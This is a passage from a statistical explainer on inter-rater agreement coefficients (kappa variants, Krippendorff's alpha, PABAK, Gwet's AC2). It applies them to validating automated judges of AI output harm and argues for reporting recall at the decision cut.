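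Real annotators can follow the same pattern as Judge B. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, use a study in which experts classified 33 fetal heart recordings as normal, suspicious or pathological. The first two experts agreed on 23 recordings. On the other ten they were one category apart, and each time the second expert chose the more serious category:

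| First expert | Second: normal | Second: suspicious | Second: pathological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Pathological | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 | 33 |

The two experts' unweighted kappa is 0.55, their linear kappa is 0.66 and their QWK is 0.77. Their within-one kappa is 1, although the second expert called twice as many recordings pathological as the first. Vanbelle and colleagues note that such disagreements can affect how doctors manage a birth.

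They suggest linear kappa for measuring how close the labels are, together with a simple figure such as exact agreement or the average distance between labels. Linear kappa is easy to interpret because it is based on the average distance between labels relative to the distance expected by chance. For example, Judge B's average distance from the humans is 0.30 points, which is 45% of the 0.67 points expected by chance. Linear kappa is also a weighted average of the kappas at each possible cut between low and high labels. They recommend QWK for measuring how well the labels distinguish between items.

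### Quadratic kappa and the intraclass correlation

They recommend QWK because it is connected to the intraclass correlation, a standard measure of reliability. The intraclass correlation is the proportion of the variation in labels that comes from differences between items rather than from differences between annotators and other errors. In 1973 Fleiss and Cohen showed that QWK is equivalent to an intraclass correlation in large samples, and Vanbelle and colleagues say that more than 20 items are enough. They take the average QWK of 0.70 among all three experts in the heart-recording study to mean that about 70% of the variability in the classifications came from differences between patients.

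The connection follows from a property of squared distances. Let $m_H$ and $m_J$ be the average labels of the human and the judge, $s_H^2$ and $s_J^2$ their variances (how widely each annotator's labels are spread) and $c$ their covariance (how far the two sets of labels rise and fall together). The average squared distance between the labels is

$$s_H^2 + s_J^2 - 2c + (m_H - m_J)^2$$

If the annotators labelled independently, the covariance would be 0 and the term $-2c$ would disappear. Putting the two versions into the formula for weighted kappa gives

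$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{s_H^2 + s_J^2 - 2c + (m_H - m_J)^2}{s_H^2 + s_J^2 + (m_H - m_J)^2} = \frac{2c}{s_H^2 + s_J^2 + (m_H - m_J)^2}$$

(This version divides by $N$ when calculating variances and the covariance. De Raadt and colleagues use the sample versions, which need a small adjustment to give the same result.)

In the example, the average human label is 1.54 and Judge B's average is 1.24. The variances are 0.948 and 0.402, and the covariance is 0.570. Judge B's QWK is therefore

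$$\frac{2 \times 0.570}{0.948 + 0.402 + 0.090} \approx 0.79$$

The last number in the denominator, 0.090, is the square of the difference between the averages. Judge B lowers every label it can, but the averages differ by only 0.30 because 70% of the outputs are already at 1, the lowest label. On the rest, Judge B's labels rise whenever the humans' do, so the covariance is high. In terms of reliability, Judge B is good at telling the outputs apart, which raises its QWK.

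The shift lowers Judge B's QWK only slightly, as two related statistics show. Leaving the difference between the averages out of the formula gives another version of the intraclass correlation and raises the score from 0.79 to 0.84. The ordinary Pearson correlation, which also ignores differences in spread, is 0.92. De Raadt and colleagues note that QWK is never higher than this intraclass correlation, which is never higher than the Pearson correlation. When two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items, for instance, QWK was 0.77, the intraclass correlation 0.81 and the Pearson correlation 0.83.

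A judge that added a point to every human label except 5 would get a very different result. It would match the humans on only the four outputs they labelled 5 (2%), and its average would be 0.98 higher than theirs. Its unweighted kappa would be −0.12 and its QWK 0.64, well below Judge B's, although neither judge is ever more than a point off. Its within-one kappa would still be 1. QWK therefore penalises a uniform shift, but the penalty depends on how many labels are already at the end of the scale and cannot shift.

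### Pass marks in essay scoring

Essay-scoring programmes have turned QWK into a pass mark. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe the rules that Williamson, Xi and Breyer set out in 2012, which testers still use widely:

- The QWK or the correlation between the engine's scores and the human scores should be at least 0.70.
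- The engine's QWK with a human should be less than 0.10 below the QWK of two humans with each other.
- The standardized mean difference should be less than 0.15. This is the engine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores (or by a pooled standard deviation).

The reasoning behind 0.70 is that, at that correlation, the engine accounts for about half of the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49) and error accounts for the rest. Vanbelle and colleagues' 70% is already a share of variation, the share due to differences between patients, so it needs no squaring.

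Judge B passes the first rule comfortably with 0.79. The second needs a human pair for comparison, which the example doesn't have, but Judge B would pass as long as two humans had a QWK below about 0.89 with each other. The third rule catches it, as the differences in the last column show:

| Judge | QWK | Standardized mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.79 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.07 |

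The rule uses only the size of the difference, so Judge B's −0.31 is about twice the limit. Judge C passes both rules. An evaluator who borrows the 0.70 threshold from essay scoring but not the check on averages would approve a judge that underrates every output above the lowest level.

Judging whether a QWK meets the threshold also requires a large enough sample. Vanbelle and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.77 for the three experts' QWK of 0.70 in the heart-recording study. Li and colleagues' first radiologist had a QWK of 0.75, with an interval from 0.54 to 0.95. Both intervals include 0.70, so neither study could establish whether the true value was above or below it. Vanbelle and colleagues also advise against fixed labels for ranges of values, such as "fair" and "substantial", because the cutoffs are subjective.

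Passing on both QWK and averages may not be enough. Casabianca and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS mention a test item on which a scoring engine had a QWK of 0.86 and a standardized mean difference of 0.01, which would normally be good enough for operational use. But the engine poorly predicted the human "true score", the average a response would get over repeated human ratings. Its squared prediction error was only 25% lower than if it had given every response the overall average. Calculating this reduction requires a sample in which several people have scored the same responses, which many validations of automated judges don't have.

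### Krippendorff's alpha for several annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have both labelled every item. In many labelling projects a pool of people share the work, so one output may have three labels and another only two. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It has the same basic form as weighted kappa:

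$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared distance between labels given to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average squared distance between any two labels in the pool, whichever items they belong to. All pairs of labels on an item count towards $D_o$, weighted so that an item with $m$ labels counts in proportion to $m$. If three people label an output 2, 2 and 3, it contributes one matching pair and two that differ. An item with only one label is left out because it has no pairs.

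The distance depends on the kind of scale. For ordinal labels, alpha doesn't assume equal steps. The distance between two categories is the number of labels in the pool that lie between them, including half of the labels in each of the two categories themselves. If $t_i$ is the number of times label $i$ occurs in the pool, the distance between $i$ and a higher category $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij} = \frac{t_i}{2} + t_{i+1} + \cdots + t_{j-1} + \frac{t_j}{2}$$

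In ordinal alpha, the distance between neighbouring categories is half the number of labels in one plus half the number in the other. We treat the humans as one annotator and each judge as the other, so each pair has 400 labels in total. Ordinal alpha is then −0.29 for Judge A, 0.66 for Judge B and 0.84 for Judge C.

Judge A's alpha is below 0 here because alpha, unlike kappa, pools the annotators' labels, so it counts differences in how often they use each score as disagreement. This suits a changing pool of human annotators, where it doesn't matter which person supplied a label. For one fixed judge compared with human labels, either statistic is defensible, but their values aren't directly comparable.

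Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below that. Judge C passes and Judge B just misses the lower threshold. That seems like the right result, but it depends on how common each label is. Since most labels in Judge B's pool are 1s, the distance from 1 to 2 is 178, while the distance from 4 to 5 is 9. After squaring, labelling a 2 as a 1 counts almost 400 times as much as labelling a 5 as a 4. The ten outputs that Judge B lowered from 4 to 3 account for less than half a percent of its total disagreement. Ordinal alpha avoids assuming equal steps by basing the size of each step on how often people use the labels, but on a harm scale, that frequency has no obvious connection with how much the labels differ in harm.

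### Choosing weights when the order is unclear

De Raadt and colleagues write that researchers generally consider the arbitrary choice of weights to be the weakness of weighted kappa. Different weights make studies hard to compare, and Tinsley and Weiss recommended against linear and quadratic kappa in 2000 for a similar reason. Supporters reasonably reply that exact and within-one agreement also rest on weights, which are at least as arbitrary as linear ones. Stating the weights openly lets readers challenge them.

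Linear and quadratic weights require ordered categories, however, and safety labels don't always have an order. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested ten language models on 6,000 prompts across twelve South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and eighteen bilingual annotators checked a 5% sample. The unweighted kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64.

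Pattnayak and Chowdhuri then calculated weighted kappa, with the labels ordered unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe. Overall agreement rose to 0.67. They took this as a sign that many of the differences were borderline cases rather than evidence of an unreliable judge, although they acknowledged that the labels are "not strictly ordinal".

The order is difficult to defend from the benchmark's own definitions. A safe reply is accurate or harmless, or includes a clear and appropriate refusal, and one of the examples is a refusal to describe violent methods. A refusal is a reply that clearly declines to answer. The same reply could reasonably get either label, so a disagreement between the two may be about wording rather than safety. But when a prompt is harmless, refusing is one of the failures the benchmark is meant to detect, and the weights still count confusing a refusal with a safe answer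 as a near miss. Ambiguous replies could equally well be placed between refusals and safe ones, and the same agreement table would then generally give a different weighted kappa. Unweighted kappa would stay at 0.64 whatever the order.

Results by prompt category also weaken the borderline explanation. With quadratic weights, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for misinformation and from 0.56 to 0.61 for deliberately ambiguous prompts, the only gains Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found statistically distinguishable from zero. It fell in three of the nine categories: from 0.66 to 0.61 for hate speech, from 0.68 to 0.63 for harmless prompts, and very slightly for harmful instructions. Weighting lowers kappa when disagreements are wide compared with those expected by chance, whereas borderline cases should produce narrow ones. In a separate error analysis of 400 replies, the judge labelled 33 unsafe replies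 safe and 15 harmless replies unsafe. In these 48 errors, 12% of the sample, the judge's label and the correct one are at opposite ends of the assumed order.

Weights are much easier to justify for a harm scale from 1 to 5, because its rubric defines a 4 as worse than a 3. The spacing between scores is still a matter of judgement. The company with three judges might decide that labelling a 4 as a 3 is ten times as bad as labelling a 2 as a 1, because only the first mistake keeps a harmful output from its reviewers. It could use those weights in Cohen's formula instead of the standard ones, provided it chose them before seeing the judges' scores.

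## The case against kappa when most labels are the same

Weights settle how much each error counts, but kappa also depends on its estimate of chance agreement, which critics have disputed for decades. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, drew attention to what researchers now call the kappa paradox, in which two annotators agree on almost everything and still get a low kappa. Suppose two people label 100 outputs as harmful or harmless, once with a balanced sample and once with a skewed one:

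| Sample | Both say harmful | Only the first does | Only the second does | Both say harmless | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Skewed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 89 | 90% | 0.11 |

In the balanced sample, each annotator calls half the outputs harmful, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the skewed sample, each calls 6% harmful. Chance agreement is then 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.887, so observed agreement can exceed chance by at most 0.113. It exceeds chance by only 0.013, so kappa is 0.11.

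### Why critics reject kappa's estimate of chance

Careful annotators don't choose labels at random, but kappa's formula treats every label as if it could have come from a weighted random draw. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, explains chance correction by supposing that annotators are unsure about some items and pick a category at random for those. On this account, lucky matches come only from the doubtful items.

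Kappa can greatly overstate how much agreement is due to chance. Suppose two annotators recognise 80 of 100 outputs as plainly harmless and toss a fair coin for each of the other 20. On average they will agree on 10 of those 20, which makes 90 agreements overall. Each will call about 10 outputs harmful and 90 harmless, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44. The formula therefore counts 82 matches as chance, although only about 10 came from coin tosses.

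Critics also object that the same annotator can get very different kappas on different samples. An annotator who correctly labels 90% of harmful outputs and 90% of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.80 against the correct labels if half the outputs are harmful, but 0.47 if 6% are. Supporters of kappa can answer that this annotator's labels are less useful on the skewed sample, because only about 36% of the outputs labeled harmful would be harmful. Both points are correct, but the critics want a measure of the annotator, while kappa describes how well the labels separate the items in a particular sample.

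### Reporting percent agreement instead

Some evaluators respond to the paradox by not reporting kappa. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote harmful requests to remove alarming words such as "steal" and tested whether ten language models would answer them. GPT-5.1 judged each response on two five-level scales, one for safety and one for how practical the advice was. The top three levels counted as unsafe on the first scale and practical on the second, and the bottom two as safe and impractical.

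To validate the judge, they compared these two-way labels with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 responses:

| Question | Judge and expert majority | 95% confidence interval | Average pair of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or safe? | 90% | 83% to 95% | 82% |
| Practical or impractical? | 94% | 89% to 98% | 77.33% |

Golchin and Wetter gave percent agreement instead of kappa because most responses fell into one class, which can inflate chance agreement and make kappa less informative. But a skewed sample can make percent agreement uninformative too. They don't report how many of the 100 responses the experts considered unsafe. If it was 90, a judge that called every response unsafe would also have matched the experts on 90%. That number is plausible, since GPT-5.1 rated an average of 81% to 98% of the responses to rewritten requests unsafe, depending on the dataset and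 the number of rewrites. With 90 unsafe responses and 90% agreement, kappa could be anything from 0 to 0.62, depending on how many of the judge's ten errors were safe responses it called unsafe. Readers could have calculated kappa from a table showing how many responses both the judge and the experts called unsafe, how many both called safe, and how many they disagreed on in each direction.

Pairs of experts agreed less often than a typical expert agreed with the majority. When three people choose between two labels and don't all agree, one pair out of three still matches. If all three experts labelled every response, average pairwise agreement of 82% on safety means they split on 27 of the 100 responses, and 77.33% on practicality means they split on 34. A typical expert therefore matched the majority on 91% of responses for safety and about 89% for practicality. These figures are slightly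 too high, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. On safety, then, the judge did about as well as a typical expert, not eight points better.

### Brennan and Prediger's coefficient and PABAK

Other critics keep the correction but change the estimate of chance. Brennan and Prediger's coefficient, from 1981, has the same formula as the G-index and so assumes that guessers use all $q$ categories equally often:

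$$\text{BP} = \frac{P_o - 1/q}{1 - 1/q}$$

Klein notes that this coefficient is equivalent to the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). With two categories it reduces to $2P_o - 1$, which is 0.80 for both the balanced and the skewed sample.

PABAK is now common in work on language models. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice to Indian users, reports it because the people who checked its translations into Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, accepted nearly all of them. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which uses an automated judge to evaluate legal simulations, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between the judge and people. Under its rules, values between 0.60 and 0.69 need support from another chance-corrected measure, and lower values can't support the paper's main claims.

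These thresholds amount to thresholds for exact agreement, because PABAK, like the T index, assumes a fixed rate of chance agreement. A PABAK of 0.70 means 85% agreement with two categories and 76% with five. If people give one label to 80% of the items on a five-point scale, a judge that always gives that label would therefore pass the 0.70 threshold.

For ordered categories, Klein gives a weighted version based on partial credit. Let $w_{ij}$ be the credit when one annotator answers $i$ and the other answers $j$, with 1 for an exact match. Chance agreement is the average credit over all the cells of the table:

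$$P_e = \frac{1}{q^2}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q} w_{ij}$$

On a five-point scale this is 0.60 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights, whatever labels the annotators used.

### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet introduced the coefficient AC1 in 2008 as a more stable alternative to kappa, and AC2 is its weighted version. Let $\pi_i$ be the average of the two annotators' shares for label $i$. Chance agreement is

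$$P_e = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}}{q(q-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \pi_i(1-\pi_i)$$

and the coefficient is again $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the average credit observed.

Without partial credit, the formula multiplies two quantities. One is $1/q$, the probability that two random guesses match. The other estimates how much guessing took place:

$$\frac{\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)}{1 - 1/q}$$

This estimate is 1 when the labels are spread evenly and 0 when they are all the same. The reasoning is that guesses would scatter over all the categories, so concentrated labels suggest little guessing. AC1's chance agreement therefore shrinks as labels cluster, while kappa's grows. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5. With five categories, its maximum is 0.2.

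In the coin-tossing example, AC1 is 0.88. Removing the ten lucky matches directly gives (0.90 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.89, so AC1 is very close to the direct result when annotators behave as its model assumes. AC1 is 0.80 for the balanced sample and 0.89 for the skewed one.

Descriptions of AC1 are sometimes misleading. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), for instance, describes its chance term as independent of the label distributions, but $\pi_i$ is calculated from those distributions. Readers also can't judge an AC1 value by the usual verbal scales for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that Landis and Koch's bands, which run up to "almost perfect", are inappropriate for AC1.

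### What a judge gets for ignoring the outputs

If two annotators ignored the outputs and each labeled a random 6% of them harmful, they would agree on 88.7% of the outputs on average. Kappa would be about 0, PABAK would be 0.77, and AC1 would be 0.87, almost the same as the 0.89 for the skewed sample. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) acknowledge that AC1 and PABAK can be positive for annotators who label independently from the same skewed distribution. They treat this as a property of the models behind the coefficients, and don't claim that any of the coefficients recovers the correct amount of reliability.

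The problem gets worse when near misses earn partial credit. The next table gives the results for the three judges in the earlier example, together with a judge that labels every output 1:

| Judge | Linear kappa | Linear BP | Linear AC2 | QWK | Quadratic BP | Quadratic AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| A (always 2) | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
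| B | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Judge A's labels carry no information about any output, yet its AC2 is 0.60 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights. Its labels are usually one point from the human ones and never more than three, so its average credit under quadratic weights is 0.93. AC2 estimates chance agreement at 0.51, but the two label distributions would produce 0.93 by themselves. The judge that always answers 1 would never send an output to a human reviewer, but it scores even higher because its labels match the most common human label and make the pooled distribution more concentrated.

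Quadratic AC2 also gives the other two judges nearly equal scores, with Judge B slightly ahead of Judge C before rounding (0.971 against 0.966). A company could use AC2 safely only if it also calculated the score that a judge who gave every item the same label would get on the same sample.

### Quarfoot and Levine's simulation

The best evidence for the alternatives comes from Quarfoot and Levine (2016). In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, they tested how much each coefficient changes when the mix of items changes but the raters don't. They started with a case in which eight experts had rated twelve geometry problems for 14 traits on a nine-point scale. Ratings for one trait, a problem's power to give students a positive view of mathematics, were heavily skewed. For that trait, kappa-type coefficients were between 0.17 and 0.20,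 while Brennan and Prediger's coefficient and AC2 were both above 0.60. When ratings were well spread, as they were for difficulty, the coefficients were nearly equal.

In their simulation, Quarfoot and Levine drew one rater's labels for 100 items from one of six distributions, which ranged from labels piled up at both ends of the scale to labels bunched near one end. They then drew seven other raters' labels from a second distribution centred on the first rater's label, and made it narrower for closer agreement. They used five such levels of agreement, plus a sixth in which the other raters ignored the first. They repeated each combination 500 times, used quadratic weights, and varied the scale from four to eleven points.

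On the nine-point scale, changing only the distribution of the first rater's labels moved Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, by between 0.35 and 0.65, and AC2 by between 0.05 and 0.13. A Fleiss's kappa of 0.7 could come from any of the five levels of agreement, so a reader couldn't tell from it how closely the raters agreed. Krippendorff's alpha varied in the same way, from 0.43 to 0.94 at one level of strong agreement.

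Kappa-type coefficients were more consistent only when the other raters labelled at random, staying at about 0 while Brennan and Prediger's coefficient ranged from −0.09 to 0.09. But the simulated guessers chose all nine labels equally often, as Brennan and Prediger's coefficient assumes. The simulation doesn't test the case in which the alternatives fail, because it had no guesser like Judge A and none that gave the popular labels at their usual rates.

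Whether stability is desirable also depends on the purpose. A bathroom scale with an error of up to a kilogram can rank adults by weight but not newborn babies. Its errors are the same for both groups, so a measure of its accuracy should be too, but a measure of how well it tells people apart should be lower for the babies. Kappa with quadratic weights measures how well annotators tell items apart, because it approximates the share of variation that comes from the items. AC2 is closer to a measure of accuracy, which suits someone who wants to know how far apart two annotators' labels usually are.

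Quarfoot and Levine recommend the alternatives but don't think they solve every problem. In several of their conditions, every coefficient rose when the scale had more points, even though the raters followed the same rule. A coefficient from a nine-point scale is therefore a poor benchmark for one from a five-point scale.

### Quadratic kappa and the scores used to calculate it

Essay scoring relies heavily on QWK. *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) lists several ways it can mislead. In the simplest example, one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 2, 1 and 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If the top category is numbered 4 instead of 3, both raters give the last essay a 4 and QWK rises to 0.78.

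The average squared distance between the raters is 0.67 in both versions. Renaming the category moves the essay they agree on further from the other two, which raises the squared distance expected by chance from 1.33 to 3.11. For ordinal labels, where the digits are only names, no fact about the essays or the raters has changed. (If a category 3 exists and neither rater used it, the larger gap may be real, but that has to be argued from the rubric.)

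They also studied what happens when exam boards combine two human scores into one. Using a public set of essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a competition for scoring software, they trained three kinds of model to predict the higher of the two human scores, their mean or their sum. Predicting the sum gave the highest QWK for all six essay questions and all three kinds of model. With their best model, the results for two of the questions were:

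| Question and measure | Higher score | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1: QWK | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Question 1: linear kappa | 0.600 | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| Question 1: unweighted kappa | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.347 |
| Question 3: QWK | 0.682 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Question 3: linear kappa | 0.596 | 0.589 | 0.543 |
| Question 3: unweighted kappa | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.324 |

On question 3, the model fails the usual QWK threshold of 0.70 if the board uses the higher human score or the mean, but passes if it uses the sum, even though the readers' scores are the same in each case. Unweighted kappa is lower with the sum, because exact agreement is harder on a longer scale. Linear kappa changes least, by about 0.03 or less on five of the six questions, and Doewes and colleagues consider it the most balanced of the three. They add that a board switching to it would need a new threshold, since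 testers set 0.70 for QWK.

They attribute the higher QWK to the longer scale. But length can't be the whole explanation, because doubling every score quadruples both the observed and expected squared distances, which leaves QWK unchanged. The sum is exactly twice the mean, so the two should give the same QWK unless the means were rounded to whole scores. If rounding is the cause, the higher QWK of the summed scores is partly justified, because they keep information that the rounded means lose.

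QWK also depends on where the most common label falls on the scale. Doewes and colleagues altered an agreement table for an essay question scored from 0 to 3, keeping exact agreement at 66% while moving more and more of the matches to a score of 1. QWK fell from 0.765 to 0.599, enough to turn an accepted model into a rejected one. They then swapped two counts on the diagonal so that most matches were at one end of the scale. QWK rose to 0.855, with the same errors and the same exact agreement. When the common label is at one end, the rare labels can be further away from it, which increases the squared distance expected by chance. Harm labels usually cluster at the harmless end, so QWK tends to be higher for safety judges than it would be if most outputs were rated 3.

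### Low kappa as a finding about the sample

Doewes and colleagues also give an extreme case of the paradox. Two raters score 1,000 essays, nearly all of them 9s, and differ on only four, but their QWK is 0.49. (The paper gives the agreement as 99.8%, but the printed scores imply 99.6%.) Only five essays received a score other than 9 from either rater, and the raters agreed on one of those five. The sample shows that both raters recognise an essay that deserves a 9, but it contains almost no evidence about whether they can recognise any other kind.

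The same pattern appears in studies that attribute their low values to the paradox. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated reasoning that language models had extracted from court decisions. On one dimension, exact agreement was 78.6% and within-one agreement was 100%, but linear and quadratic kappa were both −0.11. The paper presents AC2 as a more faithful measure. Its figures would fit, for example, a sample of 14 items in which one annotator gave the second-highest label to two items, the other gave it to a different item, and all the remaining labels were the highest. On a five-point scale, linear AC2 would then be 0.94. The negative kappa would reflect the annotators' failure to agree on any item that deserved the lower label.

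*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant class. As with Judge A, a constant label is enough to make kappa 0. The annotator may have been right every time, but the labels don't show whether the annotator would notice an exception.

*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for one attribute, although its raters agreed on all 14 models they scored. When raters agree perfectly, kappa is 1 if they used more than one category and undefined if they used only one. The 0.00 is an artefact, probably a convention for the undefined case, and shouldn't count as evidence of poor agreement.

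In the skewed sample of 100 outputs, the low kappa is a useful warning. If we take the first annotator's labels as correct, the second found one of the six harmful outputs and wrongly flagged five of the 94 harmless ones. With the same error rates on a sample that was half harmful, the two would agree on only 56% of outputs, and kappa would still be 0.11. But six harmful outputs are too few to establish those error rates. The 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful outputs the second annotator finds runs from less than 1% to 64%, so that annotator could be nearly useless or moderately good at finding them.

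Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with the observed agreement, how often each label was used, and at least one alternative coefficient. They also suggest calculating separate agreement figures for positive and negative labels. In the skewed sample, the annotators used "harmful" twelve times between them, and two of those labels were on the same output, so positive agreement is 2/12, or 17%. Negative agreement is 178/188, or 95%.

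How much the second figure matters depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner mention engineers who go through a checklist of possible aircraft defects, where part of the job is confirming that nearly every box should stay empty. A company that screens chatbot outputs also benefits when a judge correctly passes harmless ones, because this saves reviewers' time. But to find out whether the judge catches harmful outputs, the company needs more of them in its sample. If 6% of outputs are harmful, it would have to label more than 800 random outputs to get 50 harmful ones.

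## The case for testing the decision that the labels feed

The company plans to act on the judge's labels, so it wants to know whether the judge catches harmful outputs. Human reviewers check the outputs labelled 4 or 5, and nobody looks at the rest, so a disagreement matters only if it changes which outputs the reviewers see. If the judge labels a 4 as a 3, they miss a harmful output, whereas labelling a 1 as a 2 has no effect on what they see.

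### Three judges at a cut of 4

The cut is the point on the scale at which a label triggers an action, here a label of 4 or more. Recall is the share of items that humans place at or above the cut which the judge also places there. The humans gave 14 of the 200 outputs a 4 or 5. Judge A flags none of these, Judge B flags 4 (29%) and Judge C flags 12 (86%). The other rows of the table show what would happen if the company used a different cut:

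| Cut | Outputs humans flag | A also flags | B also flags | C also flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 60 | 60 (100%) | 30 (50%) | 58 (97%) |
| 3 or more | 30 | 0 (0%) | 14 (47%) | 28 (93%) |
| 4 or more | 14 | 0 (0%) | 4 (29%) | 12 (86%) |
| 5 | 4 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 4 (100%) |

Judge B has 100% within-one agreement, yet it misses ten of the fourteen most harmful outputs because it labels all ten of the human 4s as 3. If the next million outputs resemble the sample, about 70,000 will deserve a 4 or 5. Judge B will fail to send 50,000 of those to the reviewers, and Judge C will fail to send 10,000.

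Ten of Judge C's twelve wrong labels don't affect this decision, because they are 3s given to harmless outputs, and a 3 is still below the cut. The decision changes only for the two outputs that humans rated 4 and Judge C rated 1.

Recall needs to be reported with a second figure, usually precision, because a judge can get 100% recall by flagging everything, as Judge A does at a cut of 2. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that the humans agree with. At a cut of 4, Judge B and Judge C both have a precision of 100%, so neither would send reviewers any harmless outputs from this sample. At a cut of 3, ten of Judge C's 38 flags would be harmless outputs.

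Exact agreement on the two-way decision is much less useful. At a cut of 4 it is 93% for Judge A, 95% for Judge B and 99% for Judge C. These figures are so close because overall agreement is an average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the shares of positive and negative labels, as Vanbelle and colleagues show. For Judge B, positive agreement is 44% and negative agreement is 97%, but only 4.5% of the labels are positive. Reducing five labels to two therefore doesn't remove the problem of clustering.

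### Linear kappa as an average over cuts

Linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of the kappas at each possible cut of the scale, so a judge can have a respectable coefficient and still fail at the cut the decision uses. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) derives the averaging property from a result that Vanbelle and Albert published in 2009.

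The proof uses the fact that the distance between two labels on a five-point scale is the number of cuts, out of four, that separate them. A 2 and a 4, for instance, are on opposite sides of the cut at 3 and the cut at 4. The average distance between two annotators is therefore the sum of their disagreement rates at the four cuts. For Judge B these rates are 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to the average distance of 0.30 found earlier.

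The same is true of the distance expected by chance. Write $P_o(c)$ and $P_e(c)$ for the observed and chance agreement when labels of $c$ or more form one class and lower labels form the other, and $\kappa_c$ for the kappa at that cut. Then

$$\kappa_{\text{linear}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{c=2}^{5}\left(1-P_o(c)\right)}{\sum_{c=2}^{5}\left(1-P_e(c)\right)} = \frac{\sum_{c=2}^{5} w_c\,\kappa_c}{\sum_{c=2}^{5} w_c}, \qquad w_c = 1-P_e(c)$$

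Each cut's weight is the disagreement expected there by chance. For Judge B the parts are:

| Cut | Observed agreement | Expected disagreement | Share of the weight | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.85 | 0.360 | 54% | 0.58 |
| 3 or more | 0.92 | 0.199 | 30% | 0.60 |
| 4 or more | 0.95 | 0.087 | 13% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 3% | 0.00 |

The weighted average is 0.55, which is Judge B's linear kappa. The cut the company will use gets only 13% of the weight, while the cut between 1 and 2, which triggers no action, gets more than half.

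Rare labels get little weight because chance disagreement is small at a cut that very few outputs reach. If the humans place a share $h$ of the outputs at or above a cut and the judge places a share $g$ there, the expected disagreement is $h(1-g) + g(1-h)$, which is roughly $h + g$ when both shares are small. Such a cut therefore has little effect on the average.

In an extreme case, a judge could meet the essay-scoring thresholds for QWK and standardized mean difference and still never send an output to a reviewer. This would happen if it copied every human label up to 3 and answered 3 whenever the human label was 4 or 5. Its kappa would be 1 at the lower two cuts and 0 at the upper two, which together carry 12% of the weight, so its linear kappa would be 0.88, higher than Judge C's 0.85. Its QWK would be 0.91, also higher than Judge C's, and its standardized mean difference would be −0.09.

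Warrens gives a real example in which two pathologists classified 118 tissue slides from the cervix into five categories, from negative (1) to invasive carcinoma (5). Their linear kappa was 0.65, and the kappas at the four cuts were 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66. The lowest, 0.46, is for the cut between category 3, cancer still confined to the surface layer, and category 4, cancer that has begun to invade the tissue beneath. One pathologist placed 28 slides in category 4 or 5, while the other placed only 10 there, all of them among those 28.

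Within-one agreement on these slides was 95%, because the pathologists were only one category apart on 37 of the 43 slides where they differed. The linear kappa of 0.65 is a better warning, but it doesn't show that kappa was lowest at the cut between invasive and noninvasive cancer. Reporting kappa at each cut adds one line per cut and requires no new labels.

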